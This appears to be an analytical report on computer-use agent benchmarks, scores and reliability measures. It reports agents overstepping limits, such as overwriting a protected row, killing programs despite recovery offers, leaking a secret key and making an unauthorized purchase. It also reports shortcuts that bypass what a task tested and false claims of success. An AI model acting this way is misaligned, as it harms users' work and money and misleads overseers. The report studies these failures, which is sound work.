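The purchase-order task shows how agents lose track of changing information. An accountant asks the agent to fill in a form according to a manager's rules in a chat channel. While the agent works, the manager makes an exception for one camera, then raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed a late approval. Both could operate the software well enough, but neither produced a form that matched the manager's final instructions.

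Agents are also weak at knowing when to stop and ask. In a visa task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway, while Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate before continuing.

Some tasks require more precision than agents have, even when nothing changes. In one, the agent had to black out every spider in a 19-second video from a computer game. It looked at sample frames and wrote a script that placed 14 black boxes, but one box covered the wrong side of the picture and others hid too much of the background. In another task, an agent spent 202 steps rebuilding a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. The result looked plausible, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the agent received a partial score of only 0.35.

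The researchers tagged every task with the difficulties it contains, so that one task can appear in several rows below.

| What the task demands | Tasks | Opus 4.7, strict / partial | GPT-5.5, strict / partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several sources | 46 | 13.0% / 52.9% | 13.0% / 52.4% |
| Precise placement, timing or geometry | 45 | 13.3% / 43.9% | 11.1% / 51.2% |
| Finding facts the instruction leaves out | 43 | 18.6% / 50.4% | 14.0% / 47.3% |
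| Keeping many items consistent | 43 | 11.6% / 52.5% | 14.0% / 50.6% |
| Choosing between conflicting sources | 39 | 15.4% / 48.0% | 20.5% / 51.4% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 13.3% / 44.0% | 6.7% / 47.0% |
| Following a tutorial or template | 22 | 9.1% / 43.2% | 9.1% / 37.5% |
| Reacting to changes during the task | 10 | 30.0% / 45.1% | 30.0% / 46.2% |
| Acting on a moving screen | 6 | 33.3% / 36.1% | 50.0% / 57.8% |
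| Asking the user for help | 6 | 16.7% / 52.0% | 16.7% / 43.1% |

The researchers conclude that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state: missing facts, long lists of items, conflicting sources and mid-task changes. The scores in the table don't really show this, since both models do better on all four than on following a tutorial. Better support comes from the researchers' reading of individual runs, where they recorded whether an agent reached a given difficulty and failed because of it.

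An agent can pass a task without facing the difficulty it was meant to test, so it matters to read the runs. In a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, GPT-5.5 injected a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. In a hotel-booking task with a drifting pop-up, it searched the website's code for hidden commands and used those instead of the buttons. Its 50% score on tasks with moving screens is therefore weak evidence that it can handle them.

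A second analysis suggests that agents check their work poorly. GPT-5.5 used written reports to label runs by four models, and people verified the labels. Each model stopped prematurely in 75% to 83% of its runs, either giving up or announcing success with important work undone or unchecked. Running out of steps was much less common, affecting 1% of GPT-5.5's runs and 24% of Opus 4.7's.

All of the models in the analysis spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors (about 5% for Opus 4.7), even though they all left more than 80% of the workflows unfinished. A larger share of repair work wouldn't necessarily lead them to complete more workflows, since an agent first has to notice that something is wrong.

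Some failures may be caused by errors in the test. The same labels flag a possible mismatch between the agent's work and the recorded or scored state in 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the model. For instance, Opus 4.7 handled the missing visa money correctly but lost its remaining points because of a problem in the checking script. One faulty check among 27 is enough to make a finished task count as a strict failure, so the June strict scores are probably somewhat too low.

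### Scores since June

Published scores rose quickly over the following months, but the conditions changed too. The table's results come from Steel.dev, a website that tracks agent tests, except for the two rows marked as Snorkel's. Those come from the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop OSWorld 2.0.

| Agent | Strict score | Partial score | Tester and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
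| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Test's developers, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August release |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August release with changes |
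| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel's leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, August offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | Google, August offline subset |

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026. Anthropic's tests of the model included OSWorld 2.0, according to Snorkel AI (2026). Fable 5.1's strict score of 41.7% is twice the best result from June. But Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading, so the model may have improved by more or less than that comparison implies.

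The test has had two releases, dated 24 June and 8 August, and the second changed tasks and grading. Its developers advise comparing scores only within a release. OpenAI and Google used a subset of the August release that works without internet access. Anthropic averaged five runs for Opus 5, while Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon.

Scores also depend on the step limit. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Opus 4.7's partial score rises from 20.3% with 150 steps to 49.1% with 500, nearly matching GPT-5.5, whose score rises only from 46.7% to 49.5%.

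Opus 5's partial score at high settings is 68.3%, 70.2%, 70.6% or 77.7%, depending on the tester and the version. This nine-point spread is wider than the gap of about five points between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from the published figures which of those two models is better at long workflows.

Snorkel's leaderboard lists every effort setting for Opus 5 twice, without an explanation. At maximum effort, one row has a strict score of 31.43% and the other 44.33%. The rows may come from different releases. The higher score doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, but it does match 43 out of 97, so it may leave out some tasks. It may also be an average of several runs.

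Scores are safer to compare when they come from the same tester. Anthropic reports partial scores of 55.7% for Opus 4.8 and 70.6% for Opus 5. OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the same offline subset. So the models have improved at long tasks, though how many more they finish is uncertain.

Snorkel's OSWorld 2.0 board for long computer workflows doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Snorkel's website lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 only on other tests, so the 44.33% for Opus 5 may understate what the best agents can now finish.

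### A partial score becomes a success rate

The two scores are easily confused, as reporting on Sai's result shows. On 29 August 2026, Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, called Sai's 73% a "success rate" and the remaining 27% a "failure rate", and inferred that an agent could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human help.

But 73.0% is Sai's partial score. Its strict score, the share of workflows it finished, was 28.25%. That left about 78 of the 108 workflows for someone to complete or redo, whereas a 27% failure rate would have left about 29. An employer who planned staffing around the article would expect less than half of that leftover work.

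The mistake is understandable, since Cross compares Sai's 73% with the 72.6% that Simular's Agent S3 scored on the original OSWorld, where scores are success rates. Only the 72.6% is a share of tasks finished, so the similar figures don't mean that performance held steady on a harder test.

The choice of score also changes the ranking. Sai beats Snorkel's run of Opus 5 by partial score, 73.0% to 68.3%, but loses by strict score, 28.3% to 31.4%. Sai's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is ten points by partial score and one point by strict score. Epoch AI's chart of the test uses the strict score, and the accompanying data includes the partial score.

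### The same agents on six platforms

OSWorld and its successor both run on Linux, which few office workers use. In November 2026 Shen and colleagues published the first results from OS-Omni, which covers Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. It has 48 tasks for each platform and 12 more that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
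|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the rows | 77.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 58.6% |

Opus 5.5 has the highest average of the agents, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. It leads GPT-6 Astra only because the average gives the 12 combined tasks as much weight as each set of 48. GPT-6 Astra completed 201 of the 300 tasks, and Opus 5.5 completed 200.

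People performed about equally well on every platform, while the agents' performance varied. All three of these models beat the human reference on Linux, and at least one beat it on Android and on the web, but the best agent was 33.5 points behind on iOS. Each platform had only 48 tasks, so a score can easily be off by more than ten points. The 12-point gap on Windows is therefore uncertain, but the gaps on iOS and macOS are too large to dismiss for that reason.

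People needed about 68 actions on average to complete these tasks but only 201 seconds, far less time than the 1.6 hours of a typical OSWorld 2.0 workflow. Many of the iPhone tasks that agents fail therefore take a person only a few minutes.

The agents saw only the current screenshot and their three most recent steps, and on desktops they could use the mouse and keyboard but not write scripts to edit files. Agents might do better in a commercial harness with a longer memory, particularly when a task requires carrying figures from one program to another. But the agents had a similarly short memory on Linux, where they beat people, so short memory alone can't explain their weakness on Apple's systems.

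A more likely reason is a lack of practice. Developers can run as many Linux, browser and Android environments as they can afford, while macOS and iOS require Apple hardware and Windows needs activation. The agents' scores follow roughly that order. Shen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and iOS also has awkward controls, such as spinning wheels for choosing dates, which may also lower scores. If practice is the main cause, the gap could close quickly once developers invest in the missing environments.

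Weaker models are even more uneven. GLM-5.3 completed 68.8% of the Linux tasks but only 6.3% of those on Windows and 8.3% each on macOS and Android. Qwen 3.8 27B completed four of the 300 tasks, although it had finished nearly a third of the tasks in Nvidia's OSWorld-Pro.

Many of the tasks use imitation apps for banking, shopping and travel, whose records the testers can inspect afterwards. In the banking app, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In the travel app, an agent made five confirmed bookings, which was the right number, but one was a duplicate and a required one was missing, so counting the bookings would not have revealed the mistake.

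Mistakes like these are worse than stopping halfway. With a real bank account, the first would have moved the money twice, and with a real travel agency, the user would have had to cancel one booking and make another. If an agent can't tell whether a click worked, it may reasonably try again on a menu, but it needs to check the account's history before repeating a payment.

In other common but less dramatic errors, agents clicked a neighboring control, left out a file they were supposed to produce, or missed a confirmation dialog. They also made changes that looked right on the screen but never saved them. That last error is especially awkward because the user may not find out until opening the document the next day.

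### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks with checkable results. Among the newest models, Snorkel's site lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7% on version 1.1. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 59.3% and Opus 5 at 55.5%, but doesn't state the test version. The newer models probably score lower because the test versions differ, not because the models are less capable.

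Either way, the scores are a weak measure of screen control, because agents taking this benchmark can also run commands, write code, edit files and call APIs. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. An agent could complete 59.3% of a similar mix without finishing any of those tasks.

### What agents can and cannot finish

The table below sorts tasks by the best result for a single model. "Mostly done" means an agent finished more than three quarters of the tasks, and "mostly failed" means it finished fewer than half. The rows from June 2026 cover older models than the other rows do.

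| Group | Kind of task | Best share finished | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly done | Short jobs in common Linux desktop programs | 86.0% | August 2026 |
| Mostly done | Linux jobs needing dozens of actions | 95.8% | November 2026 |
| Mostly done | Tasks on websites that the tester controls | 87.5% | November 2026 |
| Mostly done | Everyday tasks on an Android phone | 81.3% | November 2026 |
| Done unevenly | Windows tasks | 66.7% | November 2026 |
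| Done unevenly | macOS tasks | 54.2% | November 2026 |
| Done unevenly | Work across a desktop and a phone | 83.3%, but 58.3% for the next-best model | November 2026 |
| Mostly failed | iOS tasks | 41.7% | November 2026 |
| Mostly failed | Desktop workflows with a median of 1.6 hours | 41.7% to 44.3% | Since September 2026 |
| Mostly failed | Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 13.3% | June 2026 |
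| Mostly failed | Work that follows a tutorial or template | 13.6% | June 2026 |
| Mostly failed | Workflows of about 2.7 to 6 hours | 0% | June 2026 |

The figure for short Linux jobs comes from Yutori and is for Claude Fable 5. The last three rows are the most likely to be out of date, because the best strict score for OSWorld 2.0 as a whole has roughly doubled since June. Later models have presumably gained on some of these tasks, but it is hard to say which without newer breakdowns by length and type.

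Reaching the end of a long workflow is often easier for agents than getting the result right. They can gather receipts, fill in most of a form, build a recognizable 3D model or cut together a plausible video. They still often fail when every amount must be right, when a late message cancels an earlier decision, or when the finished file must match exact dimensions or timings. Having an agent draft such work is therefore much safer than letting it submit the work unsupervised.

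The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to whether an agent can do it. Among OSWorld 2.0 tasks that people finish in under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents (five models averaged a partial score above 0.7) and 44.4% were hard (an average below 0.3). The exact shares aren't very informative, because the group may contain as few as nine tasks and two of the five models were weak. Still, agents often miss a drifting pop-up that a person would close without thinking.

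## From success rates to reliability

Claude Opus 4.8 completes about 83% of the short tasks in the original OSWorld and about 20% of the long workflows in its successor. The greater number of steps could by itself explain much of that drop. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, a single wrong step ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. The agent then finishes a task of *n* steps with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*, so a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failure over a long task.

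### How small errors compound

Agents take about 30 steps per task in the original test. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 on average when it was limited to one action per step. The formula gives these completion rates for tasks of the two lengths:

| Success rate per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% |

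To finish a 318-step workflow half the time, an agent needs a success rate of about 0.9978 per step, or one fatal mistake in roughly 460 steps. To finish it 95% of the time, a rate an office could depend on, it needs about 0.9998, or one fatal mistake in roughly 6,200 steps. Going from 50% to 95% therefore requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of more than 13.

Opus 4.7 finished 13.9% of the workflows in that setting, which corresponds to one fatal mistake in about 160 steps. The leading agents' scores of 79% to 83% on the original test correspond to one fatal mistake in about 130 to 160 steps. The error rate per step may therefore be similar on both tests, and the workflows' greater length may explain most of the difference in scores. The similarity is partly luck, though, because the step counts include failed runs and the two tests check results differently.

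The formula also leaves out recovery. In the invoice example, opening the wrong menu adds a step or two, while typing the amount into the tax box ruins the task only if the agent never notices. An agent that made a mistake on 2% of its steps and never recovered would almost never finish a 318-step task. If it caught and repaired nine mistakes out of ten, it would finish about 53% of the time, as often as an agent that made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

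Agents often retry without recovering. *OSWorld 2.0* reports retry loops in 56% to 95% of runs, depending on the model. In these loops, the agent repeated checks or actions without learning enough to make progress.

The assumption of independent mistakes is also wrong, because failures cluster in particular tasks. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, reports a software example on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

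### The 50% time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents because some models batch many actions into one step. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. This doesn't measure how long the agent itself takes or how long it can run unattended.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the predicted success rate is

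*S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)*

where *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. At *t = h* the rate is 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the measure and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five, grew at a similar rate but was four to six times shorter. The researchers had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

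In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of work. It put time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions at roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but growing at a similar rate. A software horizon of about 100 minutes would correspond to roughly 1 to 2.5 minutes for computer use.

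The computer-use estimate is rough. METR had only an overall score for each agent on OSWorld, without results by task length, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in its software tests. It took human times from the OSWorld study and lengthened them to allow for people's failures. It warned that this method can produce large errors when an agent's horizon is far from the typical task length in the test.

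This wasn't yet a serious problem in July 2025. The median OSWorld task took people 112 seconds, or about 155 after METR's adjustment, and the best single model in XLANG Lab's runs completed 43.9% of the tasks. A score slightly under half implies a time horizon slightly under the median, so two minutes is a reasonable starting value for that month.

### The half-life model

A 50% success rate is useful for measuring progress but too low for most delegated work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a human, however far the agent has already got.

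This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Success falls exponentially with task length, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

Under the model, the horizon for success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. For 80%, this ratio is 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured ratio of about 0.25, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For 95%, the ratio is 0.074, so an agent with a two-minute half-life would be 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about nine seconds.

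An agent's 95% horizon would need to grow by a factor of 13.5, or nearly four doublings, to reach the length of its current 50% horizon. At four months per doubling, that would take about 15 months.

Ord noticed early on that people didn't fit this pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another is that the data mix people of different ability.

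### Checking the trend against OSWorld 2.0

A rough extrapolation from METR's figures, which is not METR's own, gives a computer-use horizon of about 13 minutes in June 2026 and 23 minutes in September. It starts from a horizon of two minutes in July 2025 and doubles it every four months. That pace falls between two of METR's estimates for software. In its January 2026 update, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

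The table compares the June horizon with the strict scores on OSWorld 2.0, using one typical length for each group of tasks. The METR curve uses the slope that METR borrowed from its software tests.

| Human time | Length used | Half-life model | METR curve | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 21% | 33% | 20% | 24% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 68 minutes | 3% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
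| 90 to 137 minutes | 114 minutes | 0.3% | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 150 minutes | Under 0.1% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 260 minutes | About 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The half-life model predicts the shortest tasks well but predicts almost no success beyond 45 minutes. Both agents still finished nearly a fifth of the tasks in the group just above that length. METR's curve is closer overall. It predicts about 18% success across all 108 tasks, while the half-life model predicts about 6%. Opus 4.8, the best agent in June, finished 20.6%. Even the zeros in the bottom row are compatible with the 7% that METR's curve predicts, since that group has only 17 tasks.

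The estimates are less certain than such a close match suggests. If the starting horizon was between one and two and a half minutes, and the doubling time between 89 and 131 days, the June horizon could have been anywhere from six to 34 minutes. One test also counts newcomers' time and the other skilled users' time, and the two differ in how much an agent must get right to finish a task.

By September the extrapolation looks too low. A 23-minute horizon predicts a strict score of about 25%, but published results for the strongest agents ran from 31% to 44%. On the same curve, those scores correspond to horizons of roughly 35 to 70 minutes. Some of the difference may come from changes to the tasks and grading, and some from progress that was faster than the four-month assumption implies.

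Scores on the original test support the assumed pace. With the same slope, Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% in August 2026 converts to a horizon of about 21 minutes, compared with 19 from the doubling rule. But METR's method becomes unreliable for horizons this far above the typical length of an OSWorld task.

Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more steps. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that take people under half an hour, and on none of those that take more than two hours. Success followed human time less closely, so the paper concludes that time-horizon trends from software tasks apply only partially to computer use.

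### Why very high reliability is hard to estimate

A constant hazard rate also turned out not to fit software tasks. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew the original hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, *k*, describes how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

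For a fixed 50% horizon, a lower *k* means better results on long tasks and worse results on short ones. The agent fails more often early in a task, so it is highly reliable only on even shorter tasks. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters, using *k* = 0.6 for Hamilton's curve and METR's typical slope for METR's.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings from 50% to 95% |
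|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 1/3 of the 50% horizon | 1/14 | 1/69 | 3.8 |
| METR | 1/5 | 1/30 | 1/200 | 4.9 |
| Weibull | 1/7 | 1/77 | 1/1,160 | 6.3 |

An agent with a 50% horizon of 13 minutes would be 95% reliable on tasks that take a person 60, 27 or 10 seconds, depending on the curve. If horizons double every four months, going from 50% to 95% reliability at a given task length would take 15, 20 or 25 months. The curves differ more at 99%. In Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve was only a twentieth as long as under METR's, and Ord concluded that it was impossible to tell from the data which curve was right.

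More testing would help only if the tests were nearly perfect. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The errors Epoch AI found in OSWorld are more than enough to hide the difference between a 95% reliable agent and a 99% reliable one.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard rate even when the risk within each task is constant. The curves therefore cannot show that an agent that has started well is increasingly likely to finish. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%. The average success rate is 63% at ten minutes and 27% at an hour. The half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard, would predict only 6% at an hour if fitted to the ten-minute result.

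Running each task more than once can distinguish between these explanations. If the hazard rate within a task were constant or falling, requiring success in both of two runs would cut the 50% horizon at least in half. Zhao found a smaller cut for five leading models in METR's older data, which suggests that the hazard rises as the task goes on. The finding depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in METR's newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Another possibility is that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

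Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how much shorter tasks must be for agents to complete them reliably. For software agents, the horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would have been four times shorter if the risk of failure were constant throughout a task.

### Success every time

The same approach works for computer-use agents without any assumption about task length. The usual measure is pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds on every one of *k* attempts at the same task. If a tester runs each task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

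*C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

The tester then averages this over all tasks. A similar-looking measure, pass@*k*, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. It rises with more attempts, while pass^*k* falls.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always completes seven tasks out of ten and never completes the other three has an average of 70% and a pass^10 of 70%. An agent that has a 70% chance of completing each task has the same average but a pass^10 of about 3%. The first is much easier to use because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

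Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld. With GPT-5 as its model, the composite system Agent S3 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% all ten times. On roughly two tasks in five, then, it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They also ran six agents three times each:

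| Agent | Average success | Success in all three runs | All three as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 55% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in Agent S3 | 32.9% | 22.2% | 67% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |

The stronger agents are also more consistent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, failed 42.4% of runs on average, while Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, failed 29.8%, a 30% reduction. The share of tasks that the agent failed at least once in three runs fell by 29%, from 54.6% to 38.8%. By this comparison, consistency improved about as fast as average success, but from a lower level. Sonnet 4.6 completed slightly more tasks in all three runs than GPT-5 completed in an average run.

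Two models tested in different harnesses are weak evidence of a trend. In a broader study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models released over 24 months on two tests of general agents and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

The disagreement comes partly from what they measured. For each task they compute (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of successful runs. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore scores as perfectly consistent, and its score drops when it starts to succeed occasionally. Their overall score also covers other qualities, including whether an agent's cost varies, whether it copes with reworded instructions and whether its stated confidence matches its results. A model can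 therefore succeed on every run of more tasks without much change in its overall score.

Later studies confirm that computer-use agents still perform inconsistently, though none provides a clean comparison with 2025. *DeskCraft* (2026), a June test built on professional desktop workflows, repeated a subset of its tasks with Kimi K2.6. The model succeeded in 28.7% of single runs, but it completed 45.6% of the tasks at least once in six runs. In October, *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reported that 11.8% to 20.4% of desktop tasks, depending on the model, flipped between a zero and a positive score over three runs. These figures exclude tasks that alternated between partial and full success, so the share of tasks fully completed in some runs but not others could be higher.

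An office also needs an agent to handle new cases of the same job, and repeating one case doesn't test this well. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten different instances of each type of task in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage internal requests. One web agent succeeded on 72.7% of the instances but handled all ten for only 15.6% of the task types. Another succeeded on 77.9% of the instances and handled all ten for 48.4% of the task types. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to which agent a company could trust with a whole category of requests.

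The agent that solves the most tasks at least once may not be the most consistent. In *Bank-World* (2026), three agents each attempted 25 banking workflows eight times. Grok passed 20 workflows at least once but only one every time. Opus passed 17 at least once and six every time. A company would be better off with Opus unless it can check results and retry, in which case it might prefer Grok.

### Why the same task has different results

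Even with the same model and instructions, two runs never start from exactly the same screen. The clock shows a different time, a notification appears or a page loads more slowly. Each new screenshot affects the model's next decision, so a small difference can grow. *GUI-HARVEST* describes two runs that shared their first four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores.

To test this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the screen's appearance in ways irrelevant to the task. The share of tasks Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and Kimi's barely changed.

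Language models also choose their words partly at random, and testers can switch that off. Doing so raised OpenCUA's all-three rate from 12.5% to 18.0% and UI-TARS's from 15.2% to 20.5%, but lowered Qwen's from 22.2% to 16.6%. Removing the randomness isn't a dependable fix, because an agent that always makes the same choice can also make the same mistake every time.

Vague instructions had a larger effect on GPT-5. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the checking scripts required, its all-three rate rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Sonnet 4.6's rose from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi's from 35.7% to 38.2%. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from agents having to guess what the scripts required. Users write vague requests too, so an agent that asked for clarification when a request was unclear would be more reliable in practice, even if its control of the mouse didn't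 improve.

### Mistakes that do harm

Pass^*k* counts every failure the same, although an agent that stops and leaves a form blank does much less damage than one that pays the wrong supplier. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on older business software, separates these cases by specifying which side effects are allowed in each of its 28 tasks. A run can count as a valid failure if the agent doesn't finish but leaves the system in an acceptable state. That may be preferable to an agent reporting success and leaving incorrect records behind.

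Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. They measure risk as the probability of breaking a rule multiplied by the severity of the consequences. In one real case they cite, Operator, an early computer-use agent from OpenAI, made an unauthorized purchase without the user's confirmation.

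*OSWorld 2.0* applies eight checks to a subset of its tasks for side effects such as leaked passwords, damaged documents, full disks and expanded administrator rights. In one run, an agent published a software project that still contained a secret access key. In another, it saw that the machine had about 398 MB of free disk space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and the disk filled up. These problems may not affect the completion score, so a task can count as finished despite the damage.

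The researchers also looked for risky behavior in all 108 tasks. A run can appear in several of the indented rows below, but only once in each total.

| Behavior | GPT-5.5, tasks | Opus 4.7, tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting an application's hidden data | 16 | 14 |
| Bypassing the visible interface, total | 27 | 45 |
| – Changing the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| – Forcing programs to close | 11 | 12 |
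| – Reusing login session credentials | 7 | 5 |
| – Using hidden APIs | 6 | 3 |
| – Changing an application's internal state | 6 | 1 |

Most of these actions needn't cause harm. People also force frozen programs to close, and a change to the system environment can be as simple as installing a missing package. Agents that ignore warnings in order to continue are more worrying. One agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and dismissed its offers to recover documents, which could have lost a real user's unsaved work. The counts cover two models, with one run per task, so they don't show whether such behavior is becoming rarer.

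The best evidence of improvement comes from an internal OpenAI safety benchmark of computer-use tasks selected to provoke misbehavior. The score is the rate of misaligned outcomes, so lower is better.

| Model | Without extra safeguards | With AutoReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not given |
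| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The rate fell by a factor of nine between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%. Avoiding harm and completing work can therefore improve at very different speeds. The rate also fell by about half between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Users would have noticed a smaller change because AutoReview, a safeguard that can block an agent's actions, had already prevented most of Sol's bad outcomes. With AutoReview on, the rate of bad outcomes fell from Sol's 4.3% to 1.8%, a factor of 2.4. OpenAI ran the main comparison in a simple research harness without the confirmations its products normally require, and notes that error rates can differ in a more complex production setup.

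The benchmark is also OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't inspect its tasks. If OpenAI chose tasks on which its earlier models had misbehaved, a newer model would tend to look better on them even if it hadn't improved in general. The figures for Anthropic's models need similar caution because the models weren't tested in the harness Anthropic designed for them.

If an agent causes a bad outcome in 1.8% of tasks, and the outcomes are independent, it has about an even chance of causing at least one within 38 tasks. Ordinary office work should be considerably safer than tasks chosen to cause trouble, but an agent that handles hundreds of requests a week needs a much lower rate, especially when it can send money or delete files.

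## How fast agents work and what a finished task costs

A reliable agent can still be too slow to wait for, or cost more than the work it saves. The time an agent needs for a task is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step:

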